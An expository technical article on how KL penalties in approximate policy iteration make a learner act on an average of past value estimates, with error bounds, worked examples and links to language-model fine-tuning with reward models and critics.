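# Error averaging in KL-regularized approximate policy iteration

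## Value estimates, their errors, and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards. Many of its methods alternate between estimating how much reward each action would bring in the long run and shifting the program's behavior toward the actions with the highest estimates. The estimates are never exact, and a program that relies only on the latest ones also acts on their errors.

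In KL-regularized approximate policy iteration, the learner maximizes estimated reward minus a penalty for departing from its previous behavior. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno et al., 2020) showed that this penalty makes the learner act, in effect, on an average of its past estimates, so errors of opposite sign can offset one another. Other researchers explain differently why the penalty is useful. The disagreement matters for language models because developers routinely use KL penalties to train them.

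### States, actions and values

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state $s'$ after the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues, 2012) uses a small example that is also useful here. It has two states, with a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and two actions: "stay", which keeps the learner in its current state, and "change", which moves it to the other.

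The learner's objective is a high return, the discounted sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ Discounting keeps this sum finite when the process never ends and gives more weight to early rewards. In Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Since $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the discount factor also sets an effective number of future steps, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Error bounds depend heavily on this number, called the horizon factor.

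The Q-function of a policy, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Its average over the actions $\pi$ chooses is the value of the state, $V^\pi(s)$, and the difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the advantage of the action. $Q^*$ is the Q-function of the optimal policy. In the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal policy is to get to the second state and stay there. Staying in the second state is worth 10, changing from the first state is worth 9, and staying one more step in the first state before changing is worth 8.1.

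One does not have to add up infinitely many rewards to find these numbers. The Bellman operator of a policy takes any guess $q$ at the Q-function and returns a new one, which consists of the immediate reward plus the discounted old guess at the next step:

$$(T_\pi q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, q(s',a')\Big].$$

Each application of the operator multiplies the largest gap between the guess and $Q^\pi$ by at most $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to $Q^\pi$, the only function that the operator leaves unchanged. To improve on $\pi$, the learner can switch to the greedy policy, which in every state takes the action with the highest $q(s,a)$. A policy greedy with respect to the exact $Q^\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi$ in every state, and a policy greedy with respect to $Q^*$ is optimal.

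### The two-step scheme and its errors

Without a penalty, iteration $k$ of the procedure looks like this:

$$q_k = (T_{\pi_k})^m q_{k-1} + \epsilon_k \quad \text{(evaluation)}, \qquad \pi_{k+1} = \text{greedy}(q_k) \quad \text{(improvement)}.$$

Here $q_k$ is the value estimate, $m$ is the number of times the learner applies the Bellman operator between policy updates, and $\epsilon_k$ is the evaluation error, the difference between the estimate and the result of an exact computation. With $m = 1$ the scheme is approximate value iteration. As $m$ goes to infinity, the exact part of the evaluation becomes $Q^{\pi_k}$, and the scheme is approximate policy iteration. Scherrer and colleagues study the whole range of $m$. In policy iteration, $\epsilon_k$ is the full difference between the estimate and the true Q-function of the current policy, but in value iteration it includes only the error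 from the last step, so $q_k$ can be far from $Q^{\pi_k}$ even when $\epsilon_k$ is zero.

The error $\epsilon_k$ arises because, in any problem of realistic size, the learner cannot compute the expectation in the Bellman operator or visit every state. Davey, Shilova and colleagues (2025), in *StaQ*, attribute it to having only a sampled version of the operator, or having it on only some of the states and actions. The algorithms of Scherrer and colleagues illustrate this. The learner draws some state-action pairs, acts for $m$ steps from each, and adds up the discounted rewards. For everything after step $m$, it adds its own old estimate, $\gamma^m q_{k-1}(s_m, a_m)$, which is called bootstrapping. It then fits a function, such as a linear function or a neural network, to the resulting numbers by regression.

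The value estimate can be wrong because the sampled returns vary around their mean and because the function class may not contain the target. For linear regression on state values, Scherrer and colleagues bound the evaluation error by four times the distance from the target to the best function in the class, plus terms that shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples. More data therefore shrinks only these terms. Bootstrapped samples are unbiased estimates of $(T_{\pi_k})^m q_{k-1}$, but this target carries over errors from the old estimate $q_{k-1}$. A larger $m$ reduces the effect of those errors but requires longer trials, so the same amount of data contains fewer trials.

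### The bound without a penalty

How much can these errors cost? For the unpenalized scheme, the analysis of Scherrer and colleagues yields

$$\|Q^* - Q^{\pi_k}\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\gamma^{i-1}\|\epsilon_{k-i}\|_\infty\Big] \;+\; \frac{2\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,\|Q^* - q_0\|_\infty ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, the max norm, is the largest absolute value over all states and actions. The left side is the loss, the amount of return that the learner gives up by following $\pi_k$ instead of an optimal policy. The second term on the right comes from the starting guess $q_0$ and vanishes as $\gamma^k$. The square bracket is a discounted average of the sizes of the errors: its weights add up to almost 1 once $k$ is large, and recent errors count most. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis had proved the limiting form for policy iteration in 1996,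 with the largest error norm in place of the average. Scherrer and colleagues showed that it holds for every $m$. They also allow for mistakes in the improvement step, which add a term of their own, and which the formula above sets to zero.

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is the horizon factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ squared. One horizon factor arises because errors from many iterations add up, each discounted by its age. The other arises because a policy with a small flaw loses reward at every future step.

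With $\gamma = 0.9$, the coefficient $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is $1.8/0.01 = 180$. Errors of size 0.01 at every iteration then give an error floor, the part of the bound that never goes away, of $180 \times 0.01 = 1.8$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's return can exceed 10, so these errors may reduce the return by up to 18% of the largest possible return. The starting guess matters little by comparison, because with $q_0 = 0$ its term is at most $200 \times 0.9^k$, which drops below 0.01 after 94 iterations. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same errors give a floor of 198 in a problem where the return cannot exceed 100, so the bound gives no information.

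These are worst cases. In the two-state example, errors of 0.01 do no lasting harm because the action values in each state differ by 0.9, so the errors are too small to change which action is better. The floor is a real concern when many actions have nearly equal values.

The most important feature of the bound for the penalty is that the norm is inside the sum, applied to each error separately. Suppose the estimate for one action is 0.01 too high at one iteration and 0.01 too low at the next. The errors sum to zero, but the bound includes 0.01 twice, with slightly different weights. The bound would be the same if both estimates had been too high.

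This comes from the greedy step itself, not just from a careless proof. The greedy policy $\pi_{k+1}$ depends on $q_k$ alone, so if $q_k$ overrates an action enough, the learner takes it even if $q_{k-1}$ underrated it. The greedy step can also turn a small difference in estimates into a large difference in policy. In their example, Scherrer and colleagues compare two estimates of the state values, one that rates the first state slightly higher and one that rates the second higher by the same amount. The greedy policy for the first estimate stays in the state without reward and leaves the state with it, while the greedy policy for the second does the reverse. With $\gamma = 0.9$, full evaluation then gives the two states values of 0 and 1 under the first policy, and 9 and 10 under the second.

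Value iteration does carry old errors into the new estimate, but the Bellman operator discounts them and passes them back to the states that lead to the ones where they arose, so old and new errors at the same state are not weighted equally. Davey and colleagues reach the same form when they let the weight of the KL penalty go to zero in their own analysis of value iteration. The error floor then becomes a weighted sum of the norms of individual errors. With the penalty, the signed errors are added before the norm is taken, which gives the improved bounds.

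### Two KL penalties

For two distributions $p$ and $p'$ over actions, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p'(a)} .$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$ is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $p$ gives some probability to an action to which $p'$ gives none, and it is not symmetric. The entropy of a distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, measures how evenly it spreads its probability. Entropy is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and $\log |A|$ for one that chooses uniformly among $|A|$ actions. Moving from an even choice between two actions to a 90/10 split lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.33, and the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0.37. The drop in entropy equals the divergence, up to rounding, because $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\text{uniform}) = \log|A|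 - H(p)$. An entropy bonus is therefore the same, up to a constant, as a KL penalty toward the uniform policy.

The previous-policy penalty, of weight $\lambda$, replaces the greedy step by

$$\pi_{k+1}(\cdot|s) = \arg\max_p \Big\{\sum_a p(a)\,q_k(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot|s)\big)\Big\},$$

and the fixed-reference penalty, of weight $\tau$, replaces it by

$$\pi_{k+1}(\cdot|s) = \arg\max_p \Big\{\sum_a p(a)\,q_k(s,a) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big)\Big\}.$$

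The fixed-reference penalty limits how far the policy can get from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so if $q_k$ were the same at every iteration, the learner would reach a compromise between $q_k$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ after one update and stay there. The previous-policy penalty only limits how far the policy moves in each update, so under the same assumption the policy would keep moving and eventually approach the greedy policy. The penalties also differ in which value estimates affect the policy. With a fixed reference, $\pi_{k+1}$ depends on no value estimate except $q_k$. With the previous policy as the reference, it also depends on $\pi_k$, which the learner built from $q_{k-1}$ and $\pi_{k-1}$, and so on back to the start. The resulting policy is exactly a softmax over a weighted sum of the current and earlier estimates.

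Methods that use the previous-policy penalty are called policy mirror descent. Davey and colleagues combine it with an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$, and the averaging weight $\beta = \lambda/(\lambda+\tau)$ then determines how much of the past the policy retains at each update. Notation differs between papers. Davey and colleagues write $\eta$ for $\lambda$, while some work on language models writes $1/\eta$ or $\beta$ for $\tau$.

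### Language models as learners

A language model is a policy too, and there are two ways to set up its training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, treat it as a one-step problem, or contextual bandit. A prompt $x$ arrives, the model produces a whole response $y$ as a single action, it receives a reward $r(x,y)$, and the episode is over. With the usual fixed-reference penalty toward the base model, the aim is to maximize

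$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}).$$

The other formulation works token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because it only appends the token. A score for the finished text often makes up most of the reward, and $\gamma$ is often 1. When $\gamma = 1$, the horizon factor is infinite, so the discounted bound above does not apply and an analysis has to use response length instead. The usual reward in this setting, as given in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025), subtracts $\tau \log(\pi(a_t|s_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t))$ at every token and adds the score $r(x,y)$ at the last one. The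 logarithms sum to the log ratio for the whole response, so with $\gamma = 1$ the two formulations have the same objective.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) goes further and argues that the token-level process reduces to the one-step problem, because the state only records the actions so far and feedback comes only at the end. This is right about the objective, but the choice between the two setups still matters because the learner estimates different quantities in each, and so makes different errors.

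In the one-step problem, there are no later rewards to predict, so the Q-function is the reward itself. If the reward comes from a reward model, $\epsilon_k$ is that model's error. A reward model is a network that assigns a single score to a prompt and response. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt to give the higher score to the response labeled as better. If a learner always chose the highest-scoring response, its reward would fall short of the best response's by at most twice the model's largest error, because the model could overrate the chosen response and underrate the best one, each by up to that amount. This bound has no horizon factor, and the one-step problem involves no bootstrapping.

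In the token-level problem, a second network, the critic, estimates $V(s_t)$, the expected final reward given the text so far. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives proximal policy optimization (PPO) with a learned value network as the standard example. Many implementations of a later method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), instead compute one advantage for the whole response and assign it to every token. A critic can also be used in the one-step problem. In *SPPO* (2026), which trains models on reasoning tasks, the critic takes only the prompt as input and estimates how likely the model is to solve it.

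The critic's errors come from the sources already described: few samples, imperfect regression and, where its training targets include its own predictions, bootstrapping. These errors add to the reward model's own. The critic learns to predict the reward model's score, so even a perfect critic would reproduce every mistake in that score.

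## How the penalty makes the policy follow an average of past estimates

The penalty for moving away from the previous policy is part of the improvement step, which has an exact solution when there are finitely many actions. The averaging follows from that solution by a few lines of algebra, which hold for any sequence of value estimates, no matter how the learner arrived at them or how wrong they are.

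### One penalized update

Take a single state and leave it out of the notation. The learner looks for probabilities $p(a)$ that sum to 1 and maximize

$$\sum_a p(a)\,q_k(a) - \lambda \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi_k(a)} .$$

To handle the constraint, attach a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ to it and set the derivative with respect to each $p(a)$ to zero:

$$q_k(a) - \lambda\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi_k(a)} - \lambda - \mu = 0 .$$

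Solving for $p(a)$ gives $\pi_k(a)\exp(q_k(a)/\lambda)$ times a factor that is the same for all actions. Since the probabilities sum to 1, this factor must be one over the sum of the other terms, so

$$\pi_{k+1}(a) = \frac{\pi_k(a)\,\exp(q_k(a)/\lambda)}{Z_k}, \qquad Z_k = \sum_b \pi_k(b)\,\exp(q_k(b)/\lambda).$$

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) derives the same solution with a second set of multipliers that keep the probabilities nonnegative. These multipliers drop out because an exponential is never negative.

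This point is the maximum. If we solve the last formula for $q_k(a)$ and substitute the result into the objective, we get $\lambda\log Z_k - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{k+1})$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second is zero at $p = \pi_{k+1}$ and negative everywhere else.

Each update therefore multiplies the old probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the estimate. If one action's estimate is 0.6 higher than another's, the update multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by $e^{0.6/\lambda}$, which is 3.3 for $\lambda = 0.5$ and 1.13 for $\lambda = 5$.

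### From one update to all of them

The policy $\pi_k$ on the right-hand side came out of the same formula one iteration earlier, so it equals $\pi_{k-1}\exp(q_{k-1}/\lambda)$ up to a constant. Substituting this, and then doing the same for $\pi_{k-1}$ and every policy before it, leads back to the starting policy:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{q_0(a) + q_1(a) + \dots + q_k(a)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

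The sum has $k+1$ terms. Writing $\bar q_k$ for their plain average gives

$$\pi_{k+1}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\bar q_k(a)}{\lambda/(k+1)}\Big).$$

With a uniform $\pi_0$ this is a softmax, which makes the probability of each action proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/\text{temperature})$. A softmax is close to uniform at a high temperature and close to greedy at a low one. Here the score is the average of all estimates so far and the temperature is $\lambda/(k+1)$. Because the temperature falls toward zero as $k$ grows, the policy starts out closer to uniform and becomes nearly greedy with respect to the average.

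Without an entropy bonus, every estimate has weight $1/(k+1)$ whatever the value of $\lambda$, so a heavier penalty does not make the average include more estimates. Changing $\lambda$ affects only the temperature, and hence how fast the policy concentrates on the actions with the highest average estimates.

This leads to a discontinuity at $\lambda = 0$. The learner is greedy with respect to the latest estimate when $\lambda$ is exactly zero, but its policy approaches the greedy policy for the *average* as $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero. A small $\lambda$ drives the probabilities of low-rated actions down to roughly $e^{-1/\lambda}$. The penalty for returning to such an action is $\lambda$ times the magnitude of the logarithm of that probability, which does not vanish as $\lambda$ shrinks.

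The starting policy stays in the formula but matters less with each update. Suppose $\pi_0$ gives the worse of two actions probability 0.9, their true values differ by 0.2, and $\lambda = 0.5$. The log-odds of the better action start at $-\log 9 \approx -2.2$, and each update with exact estimates adds $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, so the learner prefers the better action from the sixth update on.

In policy iteration, $q_0$ estimates the Q-function of the first policy, $q_1$ that of the second, and so on. The average therefore includes the values of old policies, which slows learning even when the estimates are perfect.

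### An example with two actions

Suppose there is one state with two actions, A and B, and A is worth 0.2 more than B. The learner starts from an even choice with $\lambda = 0.5$ and estimates the gap between A and B four times, as $-0.3$, $0.6$, $-0.1$ and $0.6$, so its errors are $-0.5$, $0.4$, $-0.3$ and $0.4$. Each update multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{\text{gap}/0.5}$, where the gap is the estimated one. These factors are 0.55, 3.32, 0.82 and 3.32, and they move the odds from 1 to 0.55, 1.82, 1.49 and 4.95. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a learner with no previous-policy penalty and an entropy bonus of the same weight, $\tau = 0.5$.

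| Update | Estimated gap | Average gap so far | Greedy choice | Probability of A, previous-policy penalty | Probability of A, entropy bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.30 | B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | A | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.07 | B | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.20 | A | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The greedy learner switches its preferred action with each new estimate. The learner with the entropy bonus does too, because its policy also depends only on the latest estimate, but its probabilities change less sharply. The penalized learner prefers the wrong action, B, only after the first estimate, when it has no earlier estimates to average. The third estimate again favors B, but it lowers the probability of A only from 0.65 to 0.60.

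The difference in reward over four rounds is modest. The greedy learner picks the better action half the time, and the penalized learner picks it with an average probability of 0.61. The learners differ more in how easily the next error can mislead them. The penalized learner would go back to preferring B only if a fifth estimate put the gap below $-0.8$, which would take an error twice as large as any so far. For the greedy learner, an error slightly larger than 0.2 in the wrong direction is enough.

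The four errors in this example conveniently sum to zero, so the average equals the true gap. If every estimate had been 0.3 too low, the average would have stayed at $-0.1$, and the probability of A would have fallen steadily, to 0.31 after four updates. The falling temperature makes the policy increasingly favor the action with the higher average estimate, even if that average is wrong.

### Adding an entropy bonus

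With an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$ next to the penalty, the learner maximizes

$$\sum_a p(a)\,q_k(a) + \tau H(p) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_k) .$$

Both extra terms contain $\log p(a)$, one with weight $\tau$ and the other with weight $\lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(\lambda+\tau)\log p(a) = q_k(a) + \lambda\log\pi_k(a) + \text{constant}$, and dividing by $\lambda+\tau$,

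$$\log\pi_{k+1}(a) = \beta\,\log\pi_k(a) + \frac{q_k(a)}{\lambda+\tau} + \text{constant}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\tau}.$$

The old log-probabilities now shrink by the factor $\beta$ at every update. An estimate that is $i$ updates old has shrunk $i$ times, so its weight is $\beta^i$. Since $1/(\lambda+\tau) = (1-\beta)/\tau$, a learner that starts from the uniform policy follows

$$\pi_{k+1}(a) \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{h_k(a)}{\tau}\Big), \qquad h_k = (1-\beta)\sum_{j=0}^{k}\beta^{\,k-j}q_j = \beta\,h_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,q_k ,$$

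with $h_{-1} = 0$. The plain average has become an exponentially weighted one, and the temperature stays at $\tau$. The weights add up to $1-\beta^{k+1}$, which approaches 1. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward a fixed reference changes neither the weights nor the temperature and only adds the reference policy as a factor in front.

Here $\lambda$ does determine how far back the average reaches. The effective number of estimates in it is $1/(1-\beta) = 1 + \lambda/\tau$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, $\beta$ is 0.83 and the average covers about six estimates. If $\lambda$ goes to zero with $\tau$ fixed, $\beta$ goes to zero and the learner uses only the latest estimate. If $\tau$ goes to zero instead, $\beta$ goes to 1, the weights become equal, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

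In the two-action example, these settings give action A probabilities of 0.38, 0.64, 0.58 and 0.78. These are close to the earlier figures because four estimates are too few for the forgetting to have much effect. In the long run, with exact estimates, the probability of A would approach 1 without the bonus but settle at 0.88 with it, the softmax of a gap of 0.2 at temperature 0.1.

In problems with many steps, the reward at each step also includes the entropy bonus. The optimal policy is then a softmax of $Q^*_\tau/\tau$, where $Q^*_\tau$ is the optimal Q-function with these bonuses included. Davey and colleagues therefore measure progress by the distance between $Q^*_\tau$ and what we call $h_k$. Each estimate $q_j$ contributes its signed evaluation error $\epsilon_j$ to $h_k$.

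Vieillard and colleagues analyzed a scheme that also counts the KL penalty as a negative reward in the evaluation step. Davey and colleagues show that the learner can leave the penalty out of the evaluation and still average its errors. This is plausible because the derivation of the closed form uses only the improvement step.

### Errors that leave the policy unchanged

Suppose the learner adds to its estimate an amount $c_k(s)$ that depends on the state but not on the action. In the update, this multiplies the numerator for every action and the normalizer $Z_k$ by the same factor, $\exp(c_k(s)/\lambda)$, which cancels. The policy therefore stays the same, even if the added amount differs from one iteration to the next. This is why Q-values and advantages give the same policy, and why the two-action example needed only the gap between the actions.

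An evaluation error therefore affects the update only to the extent that it differs between actions. If the learner overrates one of two actions by 0.5 and the other by 0.3, the update is the same as if the errors were $+0.1$ and $-0.1$. In general, the effective size of the error in a state is half the difference between the largest and smallest errors across actions. The greedy step is also unaffected by error common to all actions. Under full policy evaluation, one may therefore subtract this common part from each error before applying the unpenalized bound of Scherrer and colleagues, which can make the bound much smaller.

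In value iteration, an error common to all actions in one state can change the relative values of actions in another, because the next estimate builds on the current one. In the two-state example of Scherrer and colleagues with $\gamma = 0.9$, moving from the first state to the second is worth 9 and staying one more step is worth 8.1. If the learner underrates both actions in the second state by 1, its policy there does not change. But at the next evaluation, moving to the second state appears to be worth $0.9 \times (10 - 1) = 8.1$, the same as staying.

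The one-step formulation of language model training has no next state for the error to propagate to. A reward model that scores all responses to a prompt too high by the same amount does not harm the policy.

### Mirror descent and dual averaging

The derivation also shows that the learner can reach the same policy by solving a different problem. Put the sum of all estimates in place of the latest one, and the starting policy in place of the previous one:

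$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_p \Big\{\sum_a p(a)\sum_{j=0}^{k} q_j(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big\}.$$

The solution is again $\pi_0\exp(\sum_j q_j/\lambda)$, up to normalization. The original form, which uses the latest estimate and a moving reference, is called mirror descent. This second form, with accumulated estimates and a fixed reference, is dual averaging, also known as follow-the-regularized-leader. Both names come from convex optimization, where the gradient takes the place of the value estimate. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) introduced both as general families of policy optimization algorithms. Vieillard and colleagues used the equivalence for approximate value iteration. With an entropy bonus, the dual averaging form updates $h_k$ and takes its softmax at temperature $\tau$.

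*Policy as Data* (2026), a paper on dual averaging for policies, uses terms that help explain why the two agree. It treats the action probabilities as one set of coordinates and the logits, the unnormalized log-probabilities, as another. The softmax maps logits to probabilities. A mirror descent update adds $q_k/\lambda$ to the logits. The probabilities determine the logits up to a constant per state, which has no effect. The previous policy therefore fully records the sum of past estimates, so a learner that stays close to it does not need to store them.

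This depends on using the KL divergence as the penalty. Suppose the penalty in the two-action example were instead $\lambda/2$ times the squared Euclidean distance between the old and new probabilities. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each update adds the estimated gap to the probability of A and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Starting from 0.5, the probability goes to 0.2, 0.8, 0.7 and then 1. If a fifth estimate of $-0.3$ comes in, mirror descent lowers the probability to 0.7, while dual averaging uses the sum of all the estimates and keeps it at $0.5 + 0.8 - 0.3 = 1$. They differ because mirror descent lost 0.3 of the fourth estimate when it cut 1.3 off at 1. This cannot happen with the KL penalty, because logits have no upper limit.

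Even with the KL penalty, mirror descent and dual averaging agree only while $\lambda$ is constant. If $\lambda$ changes between iterations, mirror descent divides each estimate by the value of $\lambda$ at the time, giving logits $\sum_j q_j/\lambda_j$, while dual averaging divides the whole sum by the current value. If the learner halves $\lambda$ before the third update of the example, mirror descent gives the last two estimates twice the weight of the first two, and the log-odds of A end at 2.6. Dual averaging weights all four estimates equally, and the log-odds end at 3.2.

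The equivalence also fails when the learner cannot carry out the update exactly, as is usual with neural networks. A policy network only approximates the maximizer, so the reference policy for the next update is slightly inaccurate, and so is the record of past estimates it contains. Storing the estimates themselves avoids this error, but the memory needed grows with every iteration.

### Earlier algorithms that average

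Several algorithms from the decade before *Leverage the Average* have the same structure, though some of them have no explicit KL penalty.

Politex, a policy iteration method from 2019, is the most direct case. In each phase it estimates the Q-function of the current policy and then makes a mirror descent update, so its policy is a softmax of the sum of all estimates. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) points out that this sum is easy to compute for tables and linear functions, by adding the table entries or weight vectors. Adding the weights of neural networks does not add their outputs, and Davey and colleagues report that the developers of Politex stored the last 10 Q-functions instead. The 2021 paper tries to estimate the average Q-function directly.

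Momentum value iteration is ordinary value iteration except that the policy is greedy with respect to an average of past value functions. The idea comes from optimization, where averaging successive gradients steadies the direction of descent. The regularized algorithm reduces to momentum value iteration when $\lambda$ and $\tau$ both go to zero while their ratio, and therefore $\beta$, stays fixed.

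Speedy Q-learning, which learns from sampled transitions, averages errors through its step sizes, also without a softmax. Its update combines the two most recent estimates so that the current estimate contains the average of the sampling errors from all rounds so far.

Conservative value iteration does not store a separate policy. It keeps one number per state and action, a preference $\Psi_k(s,a)$, and acts according to a softmax of these preferences. Its update is

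$$\Psi_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v_k(s')] + \beta\,\big(\Psi_k(s,a) - v_k(s)\big),$$

where $v_k(s)$ is a soft maximum of the preferences in state $s$. The first two terms on the right make up a new value estimate. The last one carries over a share $\beta$ of the old preferences, less an amount that depends only on the state and so does not affect the policy. Up to such amounts, the preferences are an exponentially weighted sum of all past estimates.

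With $\beta = 1$ this becomes dynamic policy programming, except that that algorithm usually takes $v_k(s)$ to be the softmax-weighted mean of the preferences. Its preferences are a plain running sum. In *Dynamic Policy Programming*, Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2012) described it as forcing the policy to change gradually. They also proved bounds on its loss that depend on the average of the accumulated errors, eight years before Vieillard and colleagues traced this averaging effect to the KL penalty.

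## Error bounds that support the averaging account

Acting on an average of estimates helps the learner only if a small average error means a small loss of return. Vieillard and colleagues proved that it does for one version of value iteration, and their theorem is the strongest result in favor of the averaging account.

### The bound for the previous-policy penalty alone

In their scheme, the learner makes the penalized policy update derived above and then computes

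$$q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi_{k+1}(a'|s')\,q_k(s',a') - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{k+1}(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot|s')\big)\Big] + \epsilon_{k+1}.$$

The theorem needs several assumptions. The scheme is value iteration. The learner starts from the uniform policy and solves the penalized maximization exactly in every state. It subtracts the KL penalty in the evaluation step as well as in the policy update. There is no entropy bonus, $\lambda$ stays constant, and no estimate exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. A learner can enforce this last condition by clipping its estimates, and the effect of clipping then counts as part of $\epsilon_k$. The theorem assumes nothing about the errors themselves. Under these conditions,

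$$\|Q^* - Q^{\pi_k}\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\epsilon_j\Big\|_\infty + \frac{4}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{v_{\max}}{k}, \qquad v_{\max} = \frac{r_{\max}+\lambda\ln|A|}{1-\gamma}.$$

This bound sums the errors with their signs before taking the norm. The coefficient has one horizon factor, while the standard bound has two. The second term on the right comes from the initialization and shrinks only as $1/k$, whereas the corresponding term in the standard bound shrinks as $\gamma^k$.

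### Why the bound holds

Let $S_k = q_0 + \dots + q_k$ be the running sum of estimates, and let

$$W_k(s) = \lambda\log\sum_a \exp\big(S_k(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

be its soft maximum in state $s$. At the exact solution of the policy update, the penalized objective equals $\lambda\log Z_k$, and because the previous policy is itself a softmax of $S_{k-1}/\lambda$, this equals $W_k - W_{k-1}$. The evaluation step therefore reads

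$$q_{k+1} = r + \gamma P\,(W_k - W_{k-1}) + \epsilon_{k+1},$$

where $P$ stands for the expectation over next states. Adding up these equations makes all the intermediate soft maxima cancel:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j = k\,r + \gamma P\,(W_{k-1} - \lambda\ln|A|) + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\epsilon_j .$$

Now divide by $k$. The left side becomes $\bar q$, the average of the estimates that determine $\pi_k$, except for a difference of $(q_k - q_0)/k$. On the right, $W_{k-1}/k$ is the soft maximum of $\bar q$ at temperature $\lambda/k$. It equals the average of $\bar q$ over the actions of $\pi_k$ plus an entropy term of at most $(\lambda/k)\ln|A|$. The result is

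$$\bar q = T_{\pi_k}\bar q + \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\epsilon_j + (\text{terms of order } 1/k).$$

So $\bar q$ almost satisfies the Bellman equation of $\pi_k$, the policy that the learner derives from it. The exact solution of that equation is $Q^{\pi_k}$, and any function that satisfies the equation to within $d$ lies within $d/(1-\gamma)$ of $Q^{\pi_k}$. This limits how far $\bar q$ can lie above the true value of $\pi_k$. A similar argument limits how far $\bar q$ can lie below $Q^*$, because the soft maximum is at least as large as the average over the actions of an optimal policy. Adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in the theorem.

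The errors average because the soft maxima cancel, and the proof uses the penalty in the evaluation step to get this cancellation. Without the penalty, each equation would contain an extra term $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k)$. These terms are never negative, so they would accumulate in the sum.

The smaller horizon factor comes instead from how slowly the average of the estimates changes. The Bellman residual of an unpenalized estimate $q_k$ consists of $\epsilon_k$ and a term of at most $\gamma$ times the change from $q_{k-1}$ to $q_k$. If the errors keep changing, the estimates can keep changing too, by an amount of order $\|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ at every iteration, and converting this into lost return adds another horizon factor. One new estimate changes the average by at most $2r_{\max}/((1-\gamma)k)$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows even if the estimates keep changing.

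### The two bounds in numbers

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $r_{\max} = 1$, four actions, $\lambda = 0.1$ and errors of size 0.01, the standard bound has an error floor of 1.8. The value bound is $v_{\max} = (1 + 0.1\times 1.386)/0.1 = 11.39$, so the start-up term of the new bound is $40 \times 11.39/k$, or about $455/k$.

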